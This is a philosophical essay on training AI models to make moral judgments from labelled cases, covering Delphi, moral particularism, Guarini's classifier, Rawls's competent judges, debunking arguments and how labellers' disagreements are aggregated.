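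Developers could correct labels by borrowing the idea of tasks with known goals. They could begin with cases where the right verdict seems beyond dispute, such as beating a prisoner for fun, and find out when labellers get these wrong. They might discover that labellers are too lenient when the wrongdoer tells the story, and adjust other labels accordingly. To do this, they must accept some verdicts as correct before the learning starts, as Chisholm recommended.

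### Does learning from examples keep researchers' values out?

If every learner needs assumptions, it matters who makes them. Delphi is a program trained on 1.7 million examples to predict people's moral judgments about short descriptions of everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that learning from examples lets researchers "minimize the role of their own value commitments". They reason that researchers who write rules have to decide which principles to consider, while those who collect many people's views on simple, familiar cases have less need to use their own moral judgment. They also concede that complete neutrality may be impossible and that they made some value-laden choices themselves.

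One such choice is which cases to include. Delphi's examples came from existing datasets. One consists of deliberately unambiguous situations, and the researchers included another partly to counteract social prejudice. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, doubt that anyone knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. They also object that some of the judgments, such as that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, aren't moral ones. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who deny a clear line between convention and morality. That may be right, but it is a controversial view about what morality is.

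Researchers also choose how to describe the cases. If the developers in our example dropped the question about profit, the householder and the servant would belong to the same type, and the model would have to give them the same verdict even if every labeller thought the profit mattered. Real descriptions also leave things out. Talat and colleagues mention an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Even one word can change a verdict. Delphi rejected 1.3% of statements that a group of people has a particular human right, but only 0.2% when researchers changed them to say that the group should have it.

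Delphi is not a pure example of learning from cases, because some of its examples came from stated principles. About 478,000 of them came from rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), the dataset that supplied these rules also included labels for attributes such as legality, cultural pressure and "moral foundations", a set of categories from psychology. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, describes its source datasets as containing norms "founded on moral theories".

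The permitted answers also matter. When judging situations, Delphi had to classify each act as positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual). The researchers counted "positive" and "discretionary" as the same answer when they measured how often Delphi got the polarity right. A model that praises every permissible act therefore scores as well as one that merely allows it. Philosophers who think that some good acts go beyond duty would want to distinguish the two answers.

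Finally, researchers have to decide what to do when people disagree. To check Delphi's written answers, Jiang and colleagues asked three people about each one and went with the majority. If two think the servant's lie is permissible and one thinks it is wrong, the label is the same as if all three had thought it permissible. Talat and colleagues object that ethics develops through argument, including dissent from accepted views, and that averaging people's current opinions can't replace that process. Researchers also have to choose whose opinions to collect, and that choice affects all the others.

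The argument for learning from examples still has some force. The researchers didn't have to decide what Delphi should conclude about most of its cases, and a large group of labellers can disagree with them, whereas a list of their own principles would reflect only their views. But this doesn't show that their values had as little influence as possible. A principle such as "lying is wrong" is easy to notice and dispute, while the decision to leave out a question about profit may affect thousands of verdicts without anyone noticing.

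### Is an inductive bias a moral criterion?

A training algorithm's inductive bias is arguably not a moral criterion, because the algorithm contains no moral rule and, without labels, its bias doesn't imply that any act is right or wrong. The same algorithm could learn to sort apples or read handwriting, and if someone reversed every moral label, it would learn the opposite verdicts just as easily. This is a good argument against the view that learners need a hidden test of right and wrong before they can begin.

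Inductive bias can strongly affect the verdicts of a model trained on labels. The four labels in our example are equally compatible with condemning and permitting the servant's lie, so the model's verdict depends on its inductive bias. Anyone who trusts that verdict is relying on the bias to be a good guide to such cases, whether or not they know what the bias is.

Some philosophers go further and argue that an inductive bias always involves values. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that learners need "canons of inference" to choose among the conclusions that fit their data, and that social and political values influence which canons people adopt. Dotan (2020) uses the no-free-lunch theorem in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* to argue that accuracy alone can't favour one theory over another, and that values are the natural way to choose between them.

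Sterkenburg thinks both arguments are hasty, since people can also adopt an assumption simply because they believe it. For example, chemists who believe each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form can examine one sample of a salt and infer the form of all its crystals. Sterkenburg accepts that practical concerns such as convenience and cost also affect the design of real systems.

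His reply works for crystals, but it doesn't remove values when the subject is ethics. Suppose developers assume that profit makes no difference to whether an act is wrong. If they only want to predict labels, this is a factual belief about the labellers that they can test by collecting more labels. But it is a moral belief if they want to know which acts are right.

Modern models may also acquire moral leanings before they are trained on any labels. Delphi's developers started from a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and it reached 86.9% held-out agreement after training on a thousandth of the examples. Much of this agreement may have come from knowledge of language and everyday facts, but people also express moral opinions in what they write. An algorithm with no moral rule can therefore start from a model that already favours some moral generalisations over others.

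Learning also requires a measure of success. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, explains that a system learns by correcting errors, which count as errors only relative to a standard. This makes it puzzling how a system could learn its ultimate values, because any standard it used to judge them would seem more fundamental. He discusses Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine can revise its estimate of what the envelope contains, but its goal stays the same. In training on verdicts, the labels correspond to the envelope. The standard is agreement with the labels, and the model doesn't learn that standard from them. The standard defines successful training but leaves open what makes an act right.

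Developers can therefore begin without a criterion of right action, and without believing that there is one. They must first choose cases, a way of describing them, a standard of success and an inductive bias, but they can revise any of these later. If a model learns the mismatch rule and condemns the passer-by who warned the family, someone can see that the verdict is wrong without having a criterion, add a label and retrain the model, although this only corrects the mistakes that somebody notices.

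## Does learning from cases show that there are principles behind them?

A model that learns from labelled cases and then judges new ones as people would must have picked up something that the cases share. Moral particularists resist calling this a moral principle, even an unstated one, because they think moral judgment doesn't need principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has suggested that neural networks might show how to learn right from wrong without them.

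### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, distinguishes two kinds of principle. Under an absolute principle, every act of some type is wrong, whatever else is true of it. If deceiving is always wrong, for example, the householder who lies to the murderer acts wrongly. Under a contributory standard, a feature counts for or against an act but doesn't settle the matter alone. Someone who thinks deception always counts against an act can still permit the householder's lie, because saving a life counts for more. W. D. Ross built a moral theory from such standards in 1930 and left people to weigh them by judgment in each case.

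Dancy thinks that morality can do without contributory standards too. His main reason is holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes in people's private lives and someone wants to protest against it, the illegality is a reason to go ahead. Reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy sees no cause to expect moral reasons to be different.

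Ross's followers can explain many of these examples in their own terms. They might say that the illegality still counts a little against the protester's act, but the value of the protest outweighs it. The verdict is the same either way, so we can't tell from it alone whether a reason now counts the other way or has only been outweighed.

Moral particularism doesn't follow from holism. Under the absurd mismatch rule from the earlier example, deception makes an act wrong when no serious harm is at stake and permissible when the act prevents serious harm. The moral effect of deception depends on the circumstances, as holists say it can, yet the rule can be stated in one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives a more serious example. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if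 the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

Dancy replies that if reasons are holistic, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". His critics answer that this depends on what makes things good or right. For instance, if goodness were simply pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasure counts in an act's favour only when it isn't malicious.

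### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, challenged moral particularists to explain how anyone learns moral words. Their argument has three steps:

1. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from finitely many examples, and can then apply the words to new cases.
2. They could not do this unless the cases followed a pattern.
3. A pattern can be stated as a principle.

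People do extend moral words to new cases, and they change their verdicts in an orderly way as they learn more. In an example from *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we hear that breaking it saved a life, and judge it right. Finally we hear that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. But if the argument succeeds, it shows only that there is a principle behind a community's verdicts, which could be the principle of the town that pays women less.

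It is also plausible to infer from successful learning that the cases follow a pattern, although the learner's inductive bias helps determine which of the many possible patterns it follows. Moral particularists can accept that there is a pattern but deny that anyone could describe it without using moral words. On this view, which philosophers call the shapelessness thesis, wrong acts may have nothing in common except that they are wrong. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends the thesis against Jackson, Pettit and Smith and concludes that moral particularism remains a live option.

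A trained model's verdict depends on the description it receives, so high agreement with the labels on held-out cases shows that the labels follow a pattern in the descriptions, at least for cases like those tested. This would be a serious problem for the shapelessness thesis if the descriptions were free of moral judgment, but they rarely are. People tend to describe acts with words such as "cheats", "bullies" or "betrays", which already express part of a verdict. A fairer test would describe the same acts in neutral language and measure how far the agreement fell.

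The final step, from a pattern to a principle, is the weakest. Philosophers on both sides mostly agree that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a complete list of possible acts, each fully described and paired with the correct verdict, would have no exceptions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides generally refuse to call such a list a principle, because it contains too much irrelevant detail and explains nothing. In our example of three yes/no questions, the list would have only eight lines, and we could write one for any set of verdicts, however arbitrary.

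Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that someone who had only memorised a list would not know how to judge a new case, so successful learners must have found something more compact. This is a good reply, but a pattern can be far more compact than a complete list and still be too long for anyone to state.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have similarly argued that a person can judge well in a full range of new circumstances only if finitely many considerations matter and they interact in regular ways. Some critics answer that nobody judges well across that full range. An experienced person may do well in most new situations and still fail in a very unfamiliar one. If so, we can explain the person's skill without assuming that principles cover every case. Likewise, if developers have tested a model only on cases resembling its training set, its success doesn't show that principles cover every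 case.

### Moral skill without stated rules

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, denied that learning from cases requires similarities that only believers in principles can accept. Here he pointed to neural networks. A network consists of simple units connected in layers, and nobody gives it any principles about lying or killing.

Dancy also describes what a person learns instead of a principle. Someone who understands the word "and" knows that it can join two claims, but also understands "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", without tracing all these uses to one core meaning. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences it can make to an act. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, explains that for Dancy past cases supply a "checklist" of features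 that might matter, much as years of repairing cars help a mechanic diagnose the next fault. But a checklist only helps us know where to look. If cruelty might count for or against an act in the next case, we need something more to reach a verdict, and Dancy says little about what that is.

Paul Churchland, a philosopher who drew heavily on neuroscience, thought that experience trains the brain to represent situations as patterns of activity across many neurons, with similar patterns for situations that call for similar responses. On his account, a person can recognise a new situation as unfair in roughly the way they recognise a face.

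In support, Churchland points out in *Rules* that chimpanzees punish juveniles that steal food from infants, although no chimpanzee can state a rule. He also describes his Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. He thinks moral skill is similar to skill in basketball, where a player couldn't recall the right rule out of 10,000 quickly enough to use it.

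These examples are good evidence that people can behave well without consulting stated rules, but weaker evidence that no principle describes what they have learned. Grammar has rules, yet speakers can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. Aunt Betty had also spent decades talking with people about right and wrong before her stroke, and she may have retained some of what she learned from it.

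### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building a small network and looking inside it. His Moral Case Classifier was a philosophical demonstration, which Guarini (2013) calls "toy-like" in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*. It had 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 1 output unit, and 24 units that served as a working memory. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with one or more motives or consequences. The network received each case phrase by phrase and learned to output 1 for "permissible" and −1 for "impermissible". Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

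Some of the cases came from Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion. She imagined that you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. If you may disconnect yourself, she argued, then a woman who is pregnant because of rape may have an abortion. Some people agree that you may disconnect yourself but reject her conclusion about abortion, because they think that disconnecting yourself only allows someone to die, while abortion kills. Guarini gave the network labels that matched their view. It classified all 37 cases of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, and all 37 cases of allowing a death for the same reason as permissible. Each group had 4 training cases and 33 test cases.

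Guarini then tested how killing and escaping a burden each affected the verdict. When he entered a killing with no motive or consequence, the network classified it as impermissible. When he replaced the act with a meaningless input and left only the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. This suggests that the two features have opposite effects on the verdict and that killing outweighs escaping a burden when they occur together.

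He also examined the network's 24 hidden units, whose values place each case in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the cases varied most, killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, escape from a burden and relief from extreme suffering moved it the other way. Guarini argued that it would be hard to explain why the parts of killing to escape a burden had such regular effects if the combination affected the verdict only as an indivisible whole. He concluded that the network had implicitly learned weak contributory standards, which fix whether a feature counts for or against permissibility but let its strength vary.

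In one case, the strength seemed to vary. Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and so escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but in the hidden layer the case lay closer to the permissible cases. Guarini's explanation was that escaping the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, but the reverse is true at the output. He thought something similar might happen in people who condemn abortion after rape but feel the force of Thomson's comparison.

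Whether the case is "closer" depends on how we measure distance. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group relative to the group's spread. Suppose the cases lie along a line. The permissible ones centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible ones centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is 3 units from the impermissible centre and 7 units from the permissible centre, so in ordinary distance it is closer to the impermissible cases. Its Mahalanobis distance is 3 ÷ 1 = 3 from the impermissible group and 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 from the permissible group, so by this measure it is closer to the permissible cases.

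This example also suggests a simpler explanation of Guarini's result. If the network classified everything above 5 as impermissible, that would include the case at 7, even though it was closer to the permissible group. This would happen only because the permissible cases were more spread out, and killing would not need to have different strengths in different layers. Guarini acknowledged that another measure might give different results and that he knew of no evidence about which measure matches human judgments of moral similarity. He replied that contributory standards are compatible with many measures. That is true, but it means his case for them has to rest mainly on the regular effects of the separate features.

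Those effects may only reflect the labels. Guarini chose the features and the verdicts, and in his verdicts killing counted against an act. A network with a hidden layer can learn the mismatch rule just as well, in which deception counts against an act in some cases and for it in others. His experiment therefore shows that a network can learn contributory standards from suitable labels, but not that every learner of morality must learn them.

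Guarini also argued more generally that if features had no standing tendency to count for or against an act, we would have to store every case separately and would be "massive lookup tables", unable to judge anything new. The mismatch rule is a counterexample. Someone who learned it from one case of each combination of deceiving and preventing harm could then judge the other four types of act, even though deception doesn't consistently count for or against an act under that rule. A learner needs some regularity to generalise, but it need not be a contributory standard.

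His argument from similarity works better against Dancy's actual view, which allows features to have default tendencies that other features can cancel. Suppose a man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he is moved. To move him, the others have to kill him in one version, wound him gravely in another, and only ask him to push harder in a third. Killing him seems morally more like wounding him than like asking him to push. That similarity would be hard to explain if the need to save everyone cancelled the case against killing. The natural explanation is that killing and wounding still count against the act, even if saving everyone outweighs them.

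### Principles too long to use

A contributory standard may need many qualifications. For example, a promise is a reason to do what you promised unless the act is immoral or someone forced you to promise, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini called a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. His later work explains that the standard must be short enough to use as a premise when deciding what to do.

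Guarini separated conditions that determine whether a feature counts at all from those that affect only how much it counts. Planning, for example, can affect how much a killing counts against an act. It usually makes the killing worse, but careful planning by soldiers in a just war might make their killing less bad. He thought we could use the standard that killing counts against an act even if nobody could list everything that affects how much it counts, but not if nobody could list the conditions under which it counts at all. A principle too long to state might still be true, but we couldn't use it as a standard.

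A large model trained on verdicts is an extreme case of this problem. Its billions of adjustable numbers define an exact function from descriptions to verdicts, and in a sense the file that contains them is a complete statement of that function. But running a model with a billion such numbers takes roughly two billion arithmetic operations for each short piece of text. A person doing one operation a second would need more than sixty years for a single piece, and would still not know why the act described was wrong.

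Whether this function counts as a principle depends on what we want principles for. Some principles guide people's decisions, and others are meant to explain what makes acts right or wrong. The model's function can't guide anyone's reasoning, although people can ask the model for its verdict and trust the answer. Its length doesn't prevent it from being an explanation, since many utilitarians think the principle of utility explains why acts are right even though people should seldom use it to make decisions. But the function may rely on features that only happen to accompany wrong acts, and these don't explain why the acts are wrong.

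Successful learning from cases therefore supports the conclusion that there is some regularity in the verdicts, though it may not be one that people can state or that explains the verdicts. This is weaker than the conclusion Jackson, Pettit and Smith wanted. Guarini thought a position between the two camps might be right, though he did not claim to have shown it. On this view, features might need strong general tendencies for anyone to learn morality at all, but have too many exceptions to list.

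People subject to a model's verdicts have a practical reason to want a surveyable principle. Sharadin (2024) points out in *Morality first?* that it is hard to contest a verdict when you can't find out what it was based on.

### Can a machine learn moral values separately?

Sharadin mainly criticises the strategy of teaching machines about moral values before other values, such as humour, prudence and truth. He thinks this strategy makes sense only if moral values matter most, the methods for teaching them will also work for other values, and different kinds of value interact mainly by outweighing one another. He doubts all three assumptions, but the one about how values interact bears most directly on holism.

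Sharadin argues that different kinds of value can strengthen or weaken each other, as well as outweigh each other. A joke may be funnier because its target is a terrible person, or less funny because its target is someone we love. Holists say that what a feature contributes depends on the other features of the case, and here that dependence holds between different kinds of value. If values only outweighed each other, a machine could learn each kind separately and then learn how to weigh them. Sharadin doesn't claim to prove that values are inseparable in this way, but he argues that many philosophers take the view seriously and that, if it is true, training on moral values alone will limit or distort what a machine learns about morality itself.

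His example supports only part of this. It shows that a machine may need to know about morality to understand humour, which is, if anything, a reason to teach morality first. To show that morality can't come first, he needs cases where a machine must understand humour to understand morality. He does say that a machine can't represent what is morally bad about mocking someone unless it also represents how funny the mockery is. That may be true of gentle teasing between friends, but it is less plausible when a crowd mocks a frightened child.

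Training on verdicts may also avoid some of the problem. People who judge whether a joke was wrong can take its humour into account without labelling it separately. A model could learn from their verdicts how humour affects the judgment, as long as the descriptions include the joke and the training cases vary in how funny they are. Sharadin warns that standard tests are poorly suited to detecting the distortion he describes. Developers could look for it by changing only how funny a joke is and checking whether the model's verdicts change when people's do.

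Sharadin suggests instead teaching all kinds of value together, which would require much richer data, or at least combining those that interact most, such as morality and prudence. Even then, a machine might recognise that a joke is funny, hurtful and politically useful without being able to tell whether to make it. Sharadin concludes that developers must either decide how to trade off such values, and say openly how they did it, or leave the choice to users.

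## Whose verdicts should count, and how can one tell?

Anyone who trains a model on human verdicts has to decide which humans to ask. The obvious choice is people with good moral judgment, but picking them by the quality of their verdicts requires already knowing which verdicts are correct. In 1951 John Rawls proposed choosing the judges without looking at what they decide.

### Rawls's competent judges

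In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls looked for a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests. He took inductive logic as his model. Logicians study how careful people weigh evidence and try to state the rules behind it, and Rawls wanted to do the same for judgments about justice. His procedure has four steps:

1. Pick out a class of competent judges.
2. Pick out the judgments they make under good conditions.
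3. Find principles that would reproduce those judgments.
4. Test the principles.

A competent judge needs normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world and the facts of the case. Competent judges must also be reasonable, which means that they follow evidence, look for reasons on both sides, stay willing to reconsider and try to allow for their own prejudices. Finally, they need enough sympathy to imagine what each interest means to the person who has it, and they must weigh that interest as carefully as if it were their own.

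Even competent judges can be frightened, bribed or rushed, so Rawls counted only their "considered" judgments. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned, and must feel certain. The conflict must be real, preferably of a familiar kind, and other competent judges must have decided similar cases the same way. The judge may think for a long time and even use a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises", but must not reach the judgment by systematically applying ethical principles.

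These conditions are stricter than the ones Rawls later gave in *A Theory of Justice*, and few training labels would meet them. For example, Kant's householder is hypothetical, and a labeller who reads a one-line description of an act hasn't heard from anyone involved.

Rawls called the third step "explication". An explication is a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them consistently to the same judgments, case by case, as the judges reached. The judges need not have had these principles in mind. But the principles must be in ordinary language that an average competent person can grasp, which rules out the billions of numbers in a trained model.

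Rawls set three tests for an explication beyond fitting the judgments. Competent judges should come to accept its principles after open discussion. The principles should help settle questions that still divide people, such as how to justify punishment. And when a principle conflicts with some of the considered judgments, the judges should sometimes feel that the judgments were mistaken. For example, people often blame others for character traits that they could not have avoided, but many withdraw the blame when reminded that nobody deserves it for such traits.

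### Does the filter make verdicts credible?

Neither of Rawls's definitions mentions the principles he hoped to find. He thought one reason to accept a principle is that competent judges seem to apply it without being aware of it. If he had defined competent judges as people who accept the principle, they would agree with it by definition, and their agreement would be no evidence for it. He excluded judgments reached by systematically applying principles for the same reason. A utilitarian who works out which act produces the most happiness and then reports that it is right has given utilitarianism no independent support.

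That removes one circularity, but the list of virtues may contain another. Rawls chose traits that experience has shown to be necessary for finding things out, and contrasted his list with ideologies that reserve moral insight for one race or class. His argument is convincing for intelligence and knowledge, because we can see how they help in other subjects, but it is weaker for sympathy. Someone who believes that family comes first will deny that a good judge gives a stranger's interests the same care as the judge's own, and Rawls says only that such habits are "believed to be necessary" for fair decisions. His definition of a judge therefore favours impartial principles before anyone has judged a case.

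Stefan Sencerz raised a broader objection in 1986. According to DePaul, he argued that filtering judgments in Rawls's way does not ensure that the surviving judgments have any significant claim to be believed. Removing known causes of error helps only if the judge has some ability to get the answer right. Astrologers, for example, may be calm, disinterested, certain and in agreement with one another, but they still can't predict what will happen next week.

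*Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) distinguishes two ways to filter judgments. A weak filter removes judgments with obvious faults, while a strong filter admits only those we have positive reasons to believe. Rawls's later conditions are a weak filter. A strong filter would answer Sencerz's criticism but, as Knight objected, would be circular.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would rather drop the filter and rely on the adjustments of reflective equilibrium to expose bad judgments. They worry that a filter discards valuable judgments, including those of people who are hesitant or have a stake in the answer. In the town that pays women less, for example, Rawls's judges would have to hear the women's side, but the women's own verdicts wouldn't count because they stand to gain from equal pay. Excluding those verdicts is a serious drawback of the filter. However, dropping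 it is safe only if somebody makes the later adjustments. If developers collect labels once and never revise them, any bad judgments among the labels stay uncorrected.

### Can anyone calibrate moral judgment?

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, observed that reflective equilibrium resembles ordinary science, in which a theory has to account for a set of observations. But scientists can check the instruments that supply their observations. When Galileo's opponents suspected that his telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the moon, Cummins says the right response was to point it at something of known size, shape and distance.

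Cummins concluded that intuition can be calibrated "only when it is not needed". To calibrate moral intuition, we would need a set of right answers from some other source. Experts' intuitions won't do, because nobody has calibrated those either. Cases on which everyone agrees won't help, because every judge would pass. A complete and well-supported moral theory would supply the answers, but anyone who had one could consult it instead of intuition.

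In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail this test too. An eye specialist checks our vision with a chart, but has to look at the chart to know whether we have read it correctly. Anyone who tested the specialist's eyes relied on eyesight as well. Hearing and touch can check sight, but nobody has calibrated them without relying on perception. Since perception is a source of knowledge if anything is, Irikefe concludes that Cummins's standard is too strict.

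This is a good reason not to demand a check that is independent of moral judgment. But it doesn't show that moral judgment is as well supported as perception, because the senses can contradict one another, which makes their agreement informative. Suppose you identify digits carved in stone, first by sight and then by touch. If you were only guessing among ten digits each time, your two answers would match about one time in ten. If they match on fifty stones in a row, you are not guessing. This inference depends on sight and touch having separate sources of error, because a shared source could make them agree even when both are wrong.

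The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that intuitions divide into separate kinds that could check each other as sight and touch do. As a partial substitute, we can compare the verdicts of people from different moral traditions, or of one person who hears the same story first from the wrongdoer and then from the victim. Agreement across such differences is better evidence than agreement among people with similar backgrounds, but it is weaker than agreement between sight and touch, because people everywhere share many biases.

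Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed in 2012 that we could calibrate intuition on some kinds of cases and extend the result to others, as long as we understood how intuition works. In the same way, Galileo's telescope could be trusted on the moon if it was accurate about towers on earth and distance made no relevant difference to the lenses. They thought philosophers did not yet understand intuition well enough to do this. Irikefe is more hopeful, and argues that we judge philosophers' cases with the same abilities we use every day, at least when the case could easily happen. He cites a study across 23 countries and 17 languages in which roughly 70% to 90% of people gave the same answer about whether a belief that is true only by luck counts as knowledge. But that question isn't a moral one, and people could agree on the answer and still be wrong.

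Developers can apply the same idea to labellers, screening out careless people by testing them on undisputed cases such as the beaten prisoner. Passing is evidence that a labeller is careful, but much weaker evidence that the labeller is right about whether the servant who lied to the poisoner should have accepted a reward.

Another difference from perception is that we can explain why eyes are mostly accurate, but not why moral judgments would be. *The Evidential Weight of Considered Moral Judgments* (Cloos, 2009) recounts a dispute about this. Norman Daniels argued that we shouldn't expect the same kind of explanation for moral judgments, because they don't report simple observable properties. Daniel Little answered that the lack of an explanation is the problem, because accidents of family, religion and schooling seem to shape moral judgments, as Hare and Singer had also complained.

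### Do the origins of verdicts discredit them?

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses an example adapted from Richard Joyce to explain how debunking arguments work. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. The discovery doesn't make the belief false, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia.

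Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on moral beliefs by tracing them to natural selection. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that selection has strongly shaped our values, and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring for children is right. If moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. Street concluded that moral truths depend on our attitudes.

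Singer's arguments are more selective. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued in 2012 that evolution undermines egoism but not the principle of universal benevolence. *Fresh Air?* describes an earlier argument, in which Singer used the psychologist Joshua Greene's research to attack testing principles against intuitions. Most people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, but permissible to divert the trolley towards one person to save the five. Greene's brain scans suggested that the thought of pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of diverting the trolley. Singer's explanation was that our ancestors could kill at close range but not by diverting a trolley, and he saw no reason to give that difference any moral weight.

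Selective debunking relies on other moral judgments. Brain scans can't show that the difference between pushing a person and diverting a trolley is morally irrelevant. Singer has to judge that it is, and someone who thinks we may not use a person's body to stop a trolley will disagree. It is legitimate to use some judgments to correct others, as we do when we measure two lines that look unequal. But Singer then needs to give a reason to think that the judgments he relies on have a better origin than the ones he rejects.

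A global argument such as Street's doesn't need to favour some moral judgments over others, but it leaves us with nothing to check them against. If you learn that a pill caused your beliefs about baobabs, you can check them in a botany book. If every moral belief is equally suspect, we can't find out whether natural selection has led us astray, or how far. If children's welfare matters, for example, then selection led us to the truth about that. Street would answer that we can't assume it matters while the reliability of such beliefs is in question. Neither side seems able to persuade the other without assuming something the other doubts.

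Dale and Saad examine what debunking arguments imply for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values. If a global argument succeeds, we can't even make a reasonable guess about which values are appropriate. Telling a system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't help, because that decision is itself a value judgment. Even an unsound argument matters if it gives us reason to be less confident in our values. Aligning a system with human preferences doesn't avoid the issue, since developers must still decide whose preferences to include. A debunking argument might count against preferences that come from hostility to outsiders, or against the ideas of fairness that developers used to choose a voting rule.

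The system might also come across these arguments itself. Dale and Saad think that hiding them from a capable model would probably fail, while teaching it to accept them could go too far. A model that learned to distrust prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might also reject the special importance of friends and family. They doubt that human feedback would solve this, because ordinary people have no training in assessing such arguments and the experts disagree. Since a bad change of values could be catastrophic and a missed improvement can usually be made later, they want systems to err towards changing too little.

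They suggest a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. To test it, one could give the members fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has a discreditable evolutionary origin, then ask them to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the rules required consensus, a single vote against would block the killing. However, the proposal faces the newspaper problem, because copies of one model told to play a utilitarian and a defender of common sense may still make the same mistakes.

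### When competent judges disagree

Disagreement is direct evidence of error, at least if each case has one correct verdict. If 70 of 100 labellers call an act permissible and 30 call it wrong, at least 30 are mistaken. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* summarises Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that, because bias and disagreement suggest that many moral beliefs are false, we aren't justified in holding our own unless we have some reason to think we formed them reliably.

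Rawls dealt with disagreement by leaving disputed cases out. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defends him against Hare and Singer by arguing that he relied on judgments that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such, and that everyone has to appeal to a moral consensus at some point. Even if that is so, a model trained only on cases where judges agree will still give verdicts on the disputed ones, and its inductive bias will determine those verdicts.

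A more common solution is to let the majority decide. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this makes sense. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, which is worse than any single judge. So a majority vote improves the labels only if the judges are fairly reliable, and Cummins said we couldn't check whether they are.

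Majority voting also has a problem when judges disagree on principle. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara judge three lies, each of which prevents serious harm. Anna thinks the householder who told one of them should have kept the door shut and said nothing. Ben thinks nobody should take money for lying. Clara thinks patients are entitled to the truth about their own health.

| Lie | Anna | Ben | Clara | Majority |
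|---|---|---|---|---|
| A householder misleads a would-be murderer | wrong | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| A servant lies to a poisoner and accepts a reward | permissible | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| A doctor hides an alarming test result from a heart patient | permissible | permissible | wrong | permissible |

The majority permits all three lies, even though all three judges agree that at least one of them was wrong. A model trained on the majority's verdicts could easily learn that any lie is permissible if it prevents serious harm, a rule that Anna, Ben and Clara all reject. It would match every majority verdict but agree with each judge on only two of the three cases.

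Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's judgments still involves moral choices, because someone has to decide who takes part, how to record their views and which rule to use for combining them. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy a short list of modest conditions, so developers have to choose which condition to give up. Even treating everyone's vote equally can be controversial. For example, if a user who objects to nudity wants their own phone to block it, Baum and Slavkovik think that settling the matter by a vote among all users would violate that person's autonomy.

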